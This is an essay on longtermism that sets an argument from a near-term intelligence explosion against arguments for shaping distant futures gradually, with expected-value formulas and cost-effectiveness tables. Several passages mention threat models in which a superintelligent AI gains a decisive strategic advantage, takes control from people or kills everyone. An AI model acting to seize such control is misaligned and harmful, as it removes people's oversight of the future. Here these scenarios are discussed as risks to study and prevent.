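# Longtermism and a near-term inflection point: how the argument from an intelligence explosion differs from arguments about distant futures

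## Longtermism and the problem of effects that fade

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. It starts from the premises that far more people may live after us than are alive today, and that their lives count for as much as ours. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, which holds that the best world is the one with the most total welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance of humanity one day settling space. Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion in 2013 from broader assumptions.

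Longtermism requires that people alive now can affect the distant future. Some longtermists argue that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress in AI, may soon settle which of several lasting futures comes about, so we need to influence only near-term events. Others argue that present actions can improve distant futures without such an event, in which case the effects of those actions must last some other way. Both groups use the same definitions and face the same objection.

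### What longtermists claim

The standard definitions come from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, a paper that now also forms a chapter of the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025). Strong longtermism goes further than longtermism: impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Greaves and MacAskill turn this into two conditions, which they apply to the most important decisions that people now face:

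- Every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
- Any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If the first condition holds, someone searching for the best options can begin by considering only far-future effects. The second condition is about where the value of those options lies. "The far future" means everything from about a century after the decision onwards. The decisions in question are how a society or a private donor spends money when no cause is off limits, and which career a person chooses. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the near-term benefits, which may themselves be large. They also defend a parallel claim about what we ought to do, rather than what would be best.

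Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form, which applies to nearly all our choices, is true.

"Benefit" here means expected benefit. The expected value of an action is the average of the values it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3.

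### How large the future might be

Greaves and MacAskill give three figures for the expected number of future beings. They count any of our descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including digital minds if these can be conscious. The scenarios behind the figures come from the researcher Toby Newberry.

| Estimate | Expected future beings | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
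| Main | 10^24 | Some small credence in space settlement or digital minds. A 0.1% chance that biological humans fill the Solar System would be enough. |
| Low | 10^18 | A one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the Solar System, and no chance of digital minds or wider settlement. |
| Restricted | 10^14 | Humans stay on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century. |

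Greaves and MacAskill intend their main estimate as a lower bound. When possibilities differ by many orders of magnitude, the largest one that gets any real credence accounts for nearly all of the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the whole Milky Way adds 10^32 future beings to the average, so how one divides the rest of one's credence hardly matters. Pessimism changes the average much less, since a 50% chance of no future people only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that readers may distrust an argument driven by tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also give the two lower estimates. Even the restricted one is more than 10,000 times the number of people now alive.

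These totals matter only if a life counts equally whenever it occurs. Economists call giving less weight to later lives a positive rate of pure time preference, and even a small rate defeats the argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, according to Greaves and MacAskill. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

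Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, as their near-term comparison. On 2020 figures from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, nets saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit on what money can do for the near future, though they concede that something more speculative, or work on behalf of farm animals, might do better. The current figure in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* is $5,500 per life, an average over funding from 2022 to 2024. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, from August 2026, GiveWell expects $276 million of nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. The differences between these figures are too small to matter in a comparison that spans many orders of magnitude.

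Bednets are also a useful contrast because their effects can be traced. In a worked example from Guinea, GiveWell (2021) traced what $4,500 bought: about 1,000 nets, of which 795 were in use, covering 1,431 people. Without nets, about twelve of those people would die in a year. The nets prevent roughly 0.6 of those deaths a year and last about two years, so they save 1.3 lives, or one life after allowing for other funders moving their money elsewhere. Surveys and trials can check most of those steps, but nobody can check an effect a thousand years away in the same way.

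### The washing-out hypothesis

Greaves and MacAskill call the resulting worry the washing-out hypothesis. Choosing one action over another now changes how good we should expect the world to be at each future moment. According to the hypothesis, this difference shrinks so fast over time that the near future usually contributes more to the total than all the time after it.

Suppose the difference halves every ten years. After a century, about a thousandth of it is left, and everything from then on adds up to about a thousandth of the total, so the total is almost the same whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or ten billion. The hypothesis threatens the whole view because a vast future is no reason to act if nothing we do changes it predictably. Raising the estimate from 10^14 people to 10^24 doesn't help if the expected effect on them is zero.

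Our actions do, in one sense, affect the distant future. Even a trivial choice, such as which day to go shopping, can alter who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are born and which descendants they have. These effects may be enormous, and they need not fade. The claim that the effects of our actions wash out over time is therefore false from what philosophers call the ex post perspective, which concerns what actually follows from an action.

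But a decision has to go by what the agent can expect beforehand, the ex ante perspective. The shopper has no reason to think that the people who will exist because of a Tuesday trip will be better off than the people who would have existed because of a Wednesday one. The unknown effects are as likely to favour one day as the other, so they plausibly cancel out in expectation, and the shopper can go by more foreseeable things. It is the ex ante version of the hypothesis that a longtermist has to defeat. (Whether such effects also cancel in weightier decisions belongs to the problem of cluelessness, which a later section takes up.)

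Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of some decisions wash out. Their claim requires only that society now has one option whose expected far-future benefits clearly exceed what bednets achieve. They add that even if no such option were known today, society could pay for research to find one, or invest its money until one appeared, so a critic would have to be nearly certain that nothing suitable exists or ever will. But research and saving only postpone the question, because someone eventually has to take an action with lasting effects.

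### Persistent states

To illustrate how an action's effects could last, Greaves and colleagues describe a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the turf, the wind rolls it back and forth, so a small push now has little predictable effect on where it will be in an hour. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. A push that makes it more likely to land in one hole than another therefore has a lasting effect without further pushing.

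The hole stands for a persistent state, a condition that we should expect to last an extremely long time once the world enters it. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other. The world is in neither yet but may settle into one in the foreseeable future, and we can act now to shift the odds. Then the expected effect of our action will not fade quickly, because whichever state the world enters should last.

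The clearest pair of persistent states is human extinction and human survival. If humans died out, they would be very unlikely to evolve again. Survival also tends to continue, although Greaves and colleagues grant that it is less persistent than extinction. The pair does not quite fit the recipe, because the world is already in one of the two states. It also matters a lot how persistent survival is. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it would last about ten centuries on average, compared with the ten thousand centuries assumed in the restricted estimate.

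Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of detecting asteroids. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone, and that early warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would therefore reduce extinction risk by about 1 in 300 billion, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion. On the main estimate of the size of the future, each $100 yields about 300,000 extra lives in expectation. On the low estimate it yields 0.3, which is roughly ten times better than bednets. On the restricted estimate it yields 0.00003, which is far worse than bednets.

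These estimates are less certain than they look. In a paper with Elliott Thornley from the same year, Greaves and MacAskill cited an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid. With 10^14 future people, that comes to $400 per life. The figures in the other paper imply more than $3 million per life for the same future population. The two projects differ, but the gap comes mainly from the initial risk, which is one in a million in the first case and about one in 15 billion in the second. The estimates differ this much even though Greaves and MacAskill regard asteroid detection as the most scientifically robust of their examples. Both calculations assume that extinction would last, but it remains very uncertain how much a given sum of money changes its probability.

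The comparison also assumes that adding more good lives is a gain. A person who cares about making lives go well but rejects that assumption may not think extinction much of a loss. Partly for this reason, Greaves and MacAskill look for persistent states in which a large population would exist either way. Their main example is a world under the lasting control of superintelligent AI, or of a dictator who got hold of it first, where the open question is how well or badly those lives go.

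### The intelligence explosion

AI systems of that kind might arrive gradually or through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the better-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would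 fall far behind.

Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In the 1959 report he had named two possible results, a Utopia and the extermination of the human race. If an intelligence explosion did decide between outcomes like these, and the outcome lasted, a person could affect the very distant future by changing the odds over a few years.

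## The two arguments, premise by premise

The claim that we can improve the distant future by changing how an intelligence explosion turns out depends on several premises, and a person can accept some and reject others. The same is true of the claim that we can improve the distant future without one.

### The inflection-point argument

An inflection point, in the sense used here, is a short period that largely settles which of several long-lasting futures comes about. (The word means something else in mathematics.) The inflection-point argument runs as follows:

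1. An inflection point is likely to come soon.
2. The outcome of that period will last for an extremely long time.
3. The possible outcomes differ greatly in value.
4. People acting now can change the probabilities of those outcomes, and they know which changes would be improvements.
5. Therefore, people who want the far future to go well should act now to make the better outcomes more likely.

This conclusion is weaker than strong longtermism, which also requires that the expected gain be much larger than any gain the same money or effort could achieve for the near future.

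The word "soon" matters because a distant inflection point gives us no reason to hurry. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill points out that if the decisive time is a century or a thousand years away, longtermists have a reason to save their resources and pass them on. They have a reason to spend now only if people alive today can do more good with a given sum than the people who would inherit it.

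The premise that the outcome will last is a separate prediction, even though an inflection point by definition settles something long-lasting. The coming decades could be as turbulent as anyone expects without producing a lasting outcome. For example, a new regime might take over the world and collapse a century later. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, treats this premise as a weak point in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

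The premise about what people can do has two parts, ability and knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole future of humanity but has no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time but can do nothing useful about it. We would be in the same position if an intelligence explosion were about to settle humanity's future but we could not tell which actions would help.

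How much a period settles is also a matter of degree. In the 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, so about two-thirds of that spread would be left for later. That is much less than "largely settles". The argument can survive the change, because a third of the uncertainty about a vast future is still a lot to influence, but someone who accepts the estimate can no longer say that everything depends on the next few decades.

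### The long-run trajectory argument

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gave a more general argument. He wrote that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which makes the expected value of the future astronomically great, and that some of our actions could be expected to change the path along which our descendants develop by a "not-ridiculously-small" amount. He concluded that what matters most, in expectation, is that we do what is best for that path. Making the future one millionth better would be a large enough change for his argument.

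Beckstead's reasoning leaves open how an action could have such an effect. One possibility is that it changes the outcome of an inflection point. The long-run trajectory argument relies on a different possibility:

1. We can do something now that changes the values, institutions or progress of the people who come after us.
2. The change will survive or grow over very long times, although no near event fixes it in place.
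3. We know that the change would make the future better.
4. Therefore, people who want the far future to go well should make such changes now.

Beckstead's examples include both changes that grow and changes that merely survive. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child later does more productive work, the parents have more time, and other people benefit from both. Many economies have grown steadily for about 200 years, and if a small addition to an economy compounds at a similar rate, these indirect benefits could eventually exceed the benefit to the child. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values can have a lasting effect without compounding, as long as parents and teachers keep passing the improvement on.

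Something can also last without its creator having made a lasting difference. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mostly gave people electric light sooner. Beckstead argues that the United States Constitution did make a lasting difference, because the particular men who wrote it could easily have written another document, and it is now hard to change. Social scientists call this path dependence. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep using because so many others have learned it. Beckstead is interested in effects that last far longer than these.

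Beckstead acknowledges that such effects are hard to foresee. He says nobody could have predicted the long-run influence of Jesus's life, and even the framers of a constitution would struggle to say which clauses will matter most. He therefore favours indirect methods, such as improving education, science and political systems. Relying on these methods makes it harder to defend the premise that we know the change would be an improvement, because the reformer has to rest on a general expectation that wiser people will make better choices, without knowing which choices. Beckstead did not claim great confidence in his conclusion.

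### Where the arguments part

The two arguments differ over what makes an effect last. In the inflection-point argument, an effect lasts because an event leaves the world in a condition that is hard to get out of. In the long-run trajectory argument, it lasts only if people pass it on or it compounds. The arguments also differ over when the decisive choice comes. If there is a near inflection point, it comes within years or decades, whereas on the trajectory argument there may never be a single decisive time.

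As an invented example, suppose a reform has a 20% chance of disappearing in each decade. It has an 80% chance of surviving for ten years, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving for 500. If an inflection point arrives in ten years and the reform improves the outcome, it doesn't matter that the reform would probably have vanished later. Without an inflection point, almost all of the reform's expected effect comes within the first century, so a longtermist has little reason to pursue it.

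So the inflection-point argument requires our own influence to last only until the event, which is a much weaker assumption than the long-run trajectory argument makes. But it also requires a prediction about the near future, which the long-run trajectory argument does not. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly and leave most of the important questions open can reject the inflection-point argument and still think that better values or institutions would benefit people for thousands of years.

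The inflection-point argument concerns how well people will live as well as whether humanity survives, so this is not what separates it from the long-run trajectory argument. The usual examples can obscure this because they focus on survival. Greaves and Tarsney note that the standard argument for longtermism starts from the risk that advanced technology will cause extinction or something irreversible and about as bad. But if a dictator used AI to keep his values in force for ever, humanity would survive and a near event would still have settled how well people will live. This would be lock-in, an event after which there is much less uncertainty about some long-run feature of civilisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that altruists should try to influence the values, institutions and distributions of power that might be locked in this century, as well as reducing existential risk.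 MacAskill predicts that the uncertainty about the future's value will fall by a third, and he attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or AI taking control from humanity.

The mistake is possible in the other direction too, since people can reduce the risk of extinction by slow and indirect means. Beckstead expects better moral values to have this effect among others. Each argument can therefore concern either survival or quality of life:

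| What is at stake | A near event settles it | No near event settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether humanity survives | Stopping a hostile superintelligence from killing everyone in the next few decades | Teaching values that make each later generation a little less likely to destroy itself |
| How well people live | Stopping a dictator from using AI to make his values permanent | Changing a social norm that parents then pass on for thousands of years |

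The phrase "trajectory change" also causes confusion. Beckstead uses "trajectory" for a rough summary of how the world will develop, including how rich and happy people are and what technology they have. He counts any change to this course, slight or significant, as a trajectory change, and gives preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. Both arguments are therefore about trajectory changes in his sense. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Trajectory change* uses a narrower definition that requires a persistent difference in total value at every point in the long-term future. That definition doesn't separate the two arguments either, because it doesn't specify what makes the difference persist.

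### Two kinds of inflection point

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". He said that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill, who collects these passages, notes that Parfit never argued for the claim in writing. Parfit did give one argument in a 2015 talk, that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once some people live elsewhere.

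MacAskill distinguishes two views that could underlie a claim like Parfit's. One is the time of perils view, which he names after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan wrote in 1994 that intelligent species on many worlds might discover science and quickly acquire the power to destroy themselves. Some would set limits on what anyone may do and survive the danger, and others would perish. On this view, our own time of perils began with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens will add to the risk, but the risk will fall within a few centuries because people will have become wiser or settled other planets.

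The argument depends on the risk of extinction falling. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, so preventing one catastrophe achieves much less. If the risk will rise further, later generations may have more important work to do than we do. MacAskill adds that high risk gives us a reason to act only if we can reduce it.

On the other view, value lock-in, people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates this view most closely with Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They expect the kind of self-improvement that Good described, and think it might make an AI system more capable than all of humanity combined within days or weeks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the first such system might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that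 its goals would then determine what happens to all the resources humanity could ever reach. Human values would shape the future only if people had managed to give them to the system.

The two views give different reasons why good outcomes would last. On the lock-in view, the same mechanism preserves good and bad outcomes, because whoever is in control stays in control. On the time-of-perils view, extinction is permanent, but survival lasts only if the danger passes. The views also differ about timing. MacAskill says that on the lock-in view, almost everything important is decided within a few decades, or a century at most, and that this period is essentially now. A time of perils could last several centuries. Parfit's claim about "the next few centuries" is therefore weaker than the premise that an inflection point is likely to come soon. We could accept his claim and still not know whether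 to act now or leave the work to our grandchildren.

A superintelligence that killed everyone would cause extinction and could also put its own goals in control of the future. MacAskill cites Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) that the total risk of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, with almost two-thirds of that risk coming from superintelligence that does not share human goals. On those figures, much of the case that we live in a time of perils depends on the same technology as the lock-in view.

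In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that "lock-in" covers two different processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, the "fittest" values become the most common through a long competition. We might influence who takes over, but if competition would select the same values wherever it started, nothing we did now would change its result.

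### The turn to the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's writings show how the emphasis has moved. In the 2020 paper he argued that we are quite unlikely to be among the most influential people who will ever live, and that altruists should generally invest their resources for later. Two years later, in *What We Owe the Future*, he wrote that "we can be pivotal" in putting humanity on the right course if we choose wisely. Hanson reads the book as claiming that roughly the next hundred years matter more than any other period of history.

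By 2025 the intelligence explosion had become the main subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. People would then have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions much faster than their institutions can cope with. To convey the speed, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They call the most important of the coming problems "grand challenges". These include AI systems taking control from people, a takeover by whoever controls the AI, new weapons, the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

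MacAskill and Moorhouse present this as an alternative to a common "all or nothing" view. That view holds that everything depends on whether people can align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend), and that an aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before there is any aligned superintelligence to help, and that some solutions have to come early. For instance, an agreement to share power is much easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the power.

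Unlike Bostrom's, this version of the inflection-point argument involves many possible outcomes, and a person who knows nothing about the technical side of AI may still be able to influence some of them. But it also has more claims to check, since each grand challenge needs its own evidence that early decisions about it will last. An intelligence explosion isn't the only development that could make present choices last. In a summary of MacAskill's 2025 essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he also lists the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He thinks such developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident.

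### Four hard cases

It is not always obvious which argument supports a given action, and sometimes the answer depends on what else one expects to happen.

Greaves and MacAskill's example of asteroid detection does not require an inflection point to be likely. The chance that a huge asteroid hits the Earth this century is tiny, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be higher than in other centuries. Detection would still have a lasting effect for the same reason as in the inflection-point argument, because an event (here, extinction) would be permanent. The reasoning differs only in that the event might come soon, rather than being likely to, so the enormous size of the future has to make up for the tiny probability.

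Even if astronomers prevent an impact, no later event secures humanity's survival. People have to keep surviving every other danger, century after century, and to that extent the case resembles the long-run trajectory argument. Settling other planets would be such an event if, as Parfit predicts, it lowers the risk. MacAskill doubts that settlement would help much, because a hostile superintelligence could probably reach other planets too.

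The inflection-point argument clearly applies to a law that shapes who builds advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, making sure that data centres and essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain are spread across democratic countries. Suppose a parliament passes a law to that effect today, and a later parliament repeals it in twenty years. If an intelligence explosion happens in the meantime, the law may have helped determine who controls the most powerful AI systems, and so which values or institutions last.

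If there is no intelligence explosion, the same law needs a different defence. Early rules sometimes outlive their original purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that early technical protocols and Section 230, an American law, still affect the internet. But a few decades of influence on the internet is very little evidence that a law about data centres would make a difference for thousands of years. The action is the same in both cases, so we should classify the reason for it.

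Beckstead lists the rise of Christianity among the events that changed the course of history and might easily not have happened. Aspects of Christian morality still influence people about two thousand years later, and believers have passed them on without any single event making them permanent. Someone who founds a religion today in the hope of a similar result relies on the long-run trajectory argument and has to assume that later followers will not use the doctrine to do harm.

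The founder could also expect value lock-in to happen one day. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord observes that if humanity's values may get locked in at some stage, improving them now could mean that better values guide us for millions of years. MacAskill makes a similar point about people who live before a lock-in and shape the values of those who live through it. On this mixed argument, the religion has to survive by itself until the lock-in, which then preserves its influence. If lock-in is 500 years away, surviving that long is nearly all the difficulty, but if it is ten years away, the founder probably doesn't have time to win enough followers.

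**A fund that pays out in 500 years.** MacAskill calculates that money invested at 5% a year after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. At the same rate, it would grow about 39-billion-fold in 500. The fund's share of world output would rise far less, because the economy would be growing too. If the fund's return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, its share rises a little over a hundredfold in 500 years. A 1% chance each year of losing everything to theft, confiscation or dishonest trustees would cancel that gain in expectation.

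The fund does no good for the distant future until somebody spends it, so neither argument applies to it directly. It gives later people a chance to act on whichever argument is sound in their time. They might face an inflection point of their own, or know far better than we do which institutions last. But the donor is betting that no inflection point in the near future will settle most of what matters. If an intelligence explosion does so within a few decades, the money will be spent centuries too late to influence the outcome.

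## What leverage over the future means and how to estimate it

Whether the 500-year fund is a good bet depends on how much good the money could do now compared with in 500 years. An action's leverage is how much it changes the expected value of the long-run future per unit of resources. MacAskill's related measure, the influentialness of a time, is the expected good one can do at that time by directly spending a unit of resources rather than investing it.

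Influentialness corresponds to the scale factor in the economist Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should spend. In that model, the good a philanthropist does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and the scale factor, which reflects the opportunities available at that time.

### What influentialness measures

The definition refers to the good that people can expect to do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and had the chance to discourage him from entering politics, but chose not to. Under this definition, that person was highly influential even though they changed nothing.

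Influentialness also depends on what people can know, which is why MacAskill's hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal time without being influential. It can work the other way too: people in the future may have worse opportunities than ours and still be more influential, because they understand science and morality better. (Whether ours is the most influential time of all is the subject of a later section.)

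The definition uses our own probabilities, even when we compare ourselves with people who will know more. Suppose we have a 60% chance of finding the right use for some money, and the right use is worth 1 unit of value. If we think some future person would have an 80% chance, giving them the money gains 0.2 units in expectation. The same method works when the options may change. If our best option is worth 1 and theirs is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the money is worth 1.25 in expectation if we pass it on. If they have only a 10% chance of the better option, it is worth 0.65, and we should spend it ourselves. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to treat future people as machines for turning resources into good outcomes.

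He leaves investment out of the comparison because, if investments reliably grow, an earlier generation can always save its money and give a larger sum to a later one. The earlier generation would then always rank higher.

People alive at the same time can differ enormously in what they are able to do. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who has no access to the best opportunities of our time. He therefore suggests applying the measure to a particular person at a particular time. A donor can then ask whom to give money to as well as when.

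### Where the definition is unclear

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that this definition leaves several important things unsettled, including whose beliefs matter. MacAskill says that an educated European in 1600 was less influential than we are, partly because they knew so little science. But if we use our own probabilities to value the options open to that person, their ignorance makes no difference to how good those options were. Similarly, bad moral beliefs make people less likely to choose the best option, but they don't reduce the good that people could do.

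Mogensen's repair, which he credits to Ben Eggleston and an anonymous referee, is to ask how much good the person would have done if they had tried to do the most good. We use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and our own to value that choice. A well-meaning European in 1600 might have paid for a witch hunt, for example, which we would not value highly. Some people who wanted to do the most good would have invested their money, so we have to imagine them trying to do the most good by spending it. Mogensen finds this unnatural but not obviously fatal.

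Mogensen thinks the distinction between spending and investing raises a deeper problem. MacAskill counts two things as investment: saving money, and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Yet he treats the chance to shape the values of 1600, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible opportunity for direct spending. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since one can persuade people to abolish judicial torture without turning any of them into impartial altruists. But Mogensen wonders why anyone would draw the line there. It is also unclear how to classify spending money on recruitment, or making altruists more powerful without making them more numerous. One could naturally define investing as using resources for the sake of a distant benefit, but then everything longtermists do for the far future is investment, and they no longer have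 to choose between spending and investing.

Where we draw this line affects how the two arguments compare. The long-run trajectory argument relies on changing what later people believe and what they can do. If all such influence counts as investment, hardly any of it counts toward how influential our time is, and the inflection-point argument comes out stronger by definition.

Mogensen also asks whether a more influential time is one when spending does more good, or one when spending has a bigger advantage over investing. The advantage over investing is what matters when deciding whether to spend now. Suppose that spending and investing have always done equal good, and that both have become steadily more effective. Someone who looked only at spending would see a rising trend and decide to wait, even though investing is never better than spending.

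From here on, influentialness means what well-meaning people would achieve by spending, given what they knew, evaluated using our probabilities. Investing means giving later people money or committed allies and leaving them to decide what to do. An attempt to change values or institutions counts as spending. The distinction is not always clear, since a better school system both changes values and leaves later people better able to decide for themselves. Someone deciding what to do today mostly avoids the problem of whose beliefs to use, because they use their own.

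### A formula for each argument

It helps to write down what each argument has to multiply or add. The two formulas below are simplifications made for this comparison and do not come from the literature. For the inflection-point argument:

Gain = P(the period comes within reach) × P(its outcome lasts, given that it comes) × change in the probability of the better outcome × difference in value

"Within reach" means soon enough that our influence lasts until then. The change in probability is a net change, which counts the chance of making things worse as well as better. If an action has a 60% chance of improving the odds and a 40% chance of worsening them by the same amount, the net change is a fifth of that amount.

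For the long-run trajectory argument:

Gain = the sum, over every future year, of P(the effect still exists) × its value in that year

The sum follows the same idea as *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where Ord draws the value of humanity's future as a curve over time. The value of altering our trajectory is the area between the original curve and the new one. If the effect is worth the same amount *d* in every year it lasts, and has the same chance *k* of disappearing each year, the first year contributes *d*, the second *d*(1 − *k*), the third *d*(1 − *k*)², and so on, for a total of *d*/*k*.

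The numbers in this example are invented. An inflection point has a 50% chance of coming within reach and, if it comes, a 20% chance of a lasting outcome. Someone raises the probability of the better outcome by one in a million. The better outcome is worth 10^14 more lives than the worse one, the entire restricted estimate of the future. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10^-6 × 10^14, or ten million lives.

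By comparison, a reform might save 1,000 lives a year for as long as it exists. If it has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, it lasts 100 years on average and saves 100,000 lives. About 63,000 of those lives come in the first century, so they don't count as a far-future benefit. To match the ten million lives, the reform would need a 0.01% chance of disappearing each year, so that it lasted 10,000 years on average.

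Leverage depends on cost as well as these gains. If each project cost $1 billion, the attempt to influence the inflection point would save one life per $100. The reform with the 1% loss rate would save 0.01 lives per $100, which is less than the 0.025 that Greaves and MacAskill use for bednets.

The inflection-point argument therefore needs only a tiny shift in the odds of a near event, provided that the outcome lasts afterwards, whereas the reform has to last from the start. Durability matters just as much to the inflection-point argument, but it is easy to overlook because it is partly hidden in the last term, the difference in lives. A difference of 10^14 lives assumes that the outcome lasts for a million years. If it lasted for only a thousand, the difference would be 10^11 lives and the expected gain would be 10,000 lives, a tenth of what the fragile reform achieves.

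The two formulas also differ in their least certain input. In the first, it is probably the change in probability. Nobody can observe a shift of one in a million, and if the true figure were one in a billion, the gain would again be 10,000 lives. In the second, it is the loss rate. Suppose an institution has existed for 200 years. It had a 98% chance of lasting that long if its annual loss rate was 0.01%, and a 37% chance if the rate was 0.5%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, although the totals implied by the two rates differ by a factor of fifty.

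An effect might also grow while it lasts, as Beckstead hopes some will. If the reform's yearly value rose by 0.5% a year and its loss rate stayed at 1%, the total would roughly double. If growth matched or outpaced the loss rate, the sum would keep rising until something stopped it, and the answer would depend almost entirely on when that happened. (Christian Tarsney has a more careful model of fading effects, which a later section describes.)

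### Estimates for AI and asteroids

Greaves and MacAskill published estimates of this kind in 2021. For AI, they start from expert opinion, which tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. They think even a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of those catastrophes. The money would therefore cut the risk by at least 1% of 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000. This calculation has fewer steps than the first formula because the 0.1% already covers the chance that the technology arrives, that something goes wrong and that the damage is permanent.

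Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid example is the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to find any large objects on course to hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km across and, over 99% of the sky, all those at least 10 km across. They estimate that each $100 reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 in 10^16. The survey's value lies in the benefit people could expect from it beforehand, since it found no such asteroid heading for the Earth and so has not prevented an extinction.

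They make a similar calculation for pandemics. They take three published methods for estimating the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century, average the two lowest results, and get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower this risk by 1%.

| Spending | Lives per $100, main estimate (10^24 future beings) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
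| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion on AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| $250 billion on health systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, the asteroid survey is only twice as good as bednets and the health spending is slightly worse. AI is the only one of the three that beats bednets by a wide margin even if humanity never leaves the Earth. (The table ignores what people now alive gain from lower risk, which Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue can justify such spending without longtermism.)

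### Which inputs are measured

The inputs for the asteroid survey come from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* Based on the record of past impacts, the chance that an object 10 km or more across hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, but notes that scientists disagree about whether it could. He also assumes a 5% chance that early warning would avert the damage, and calls this figure a "place-holder". There is very little evidence to base it on, because nobody has ever prevented an impact.

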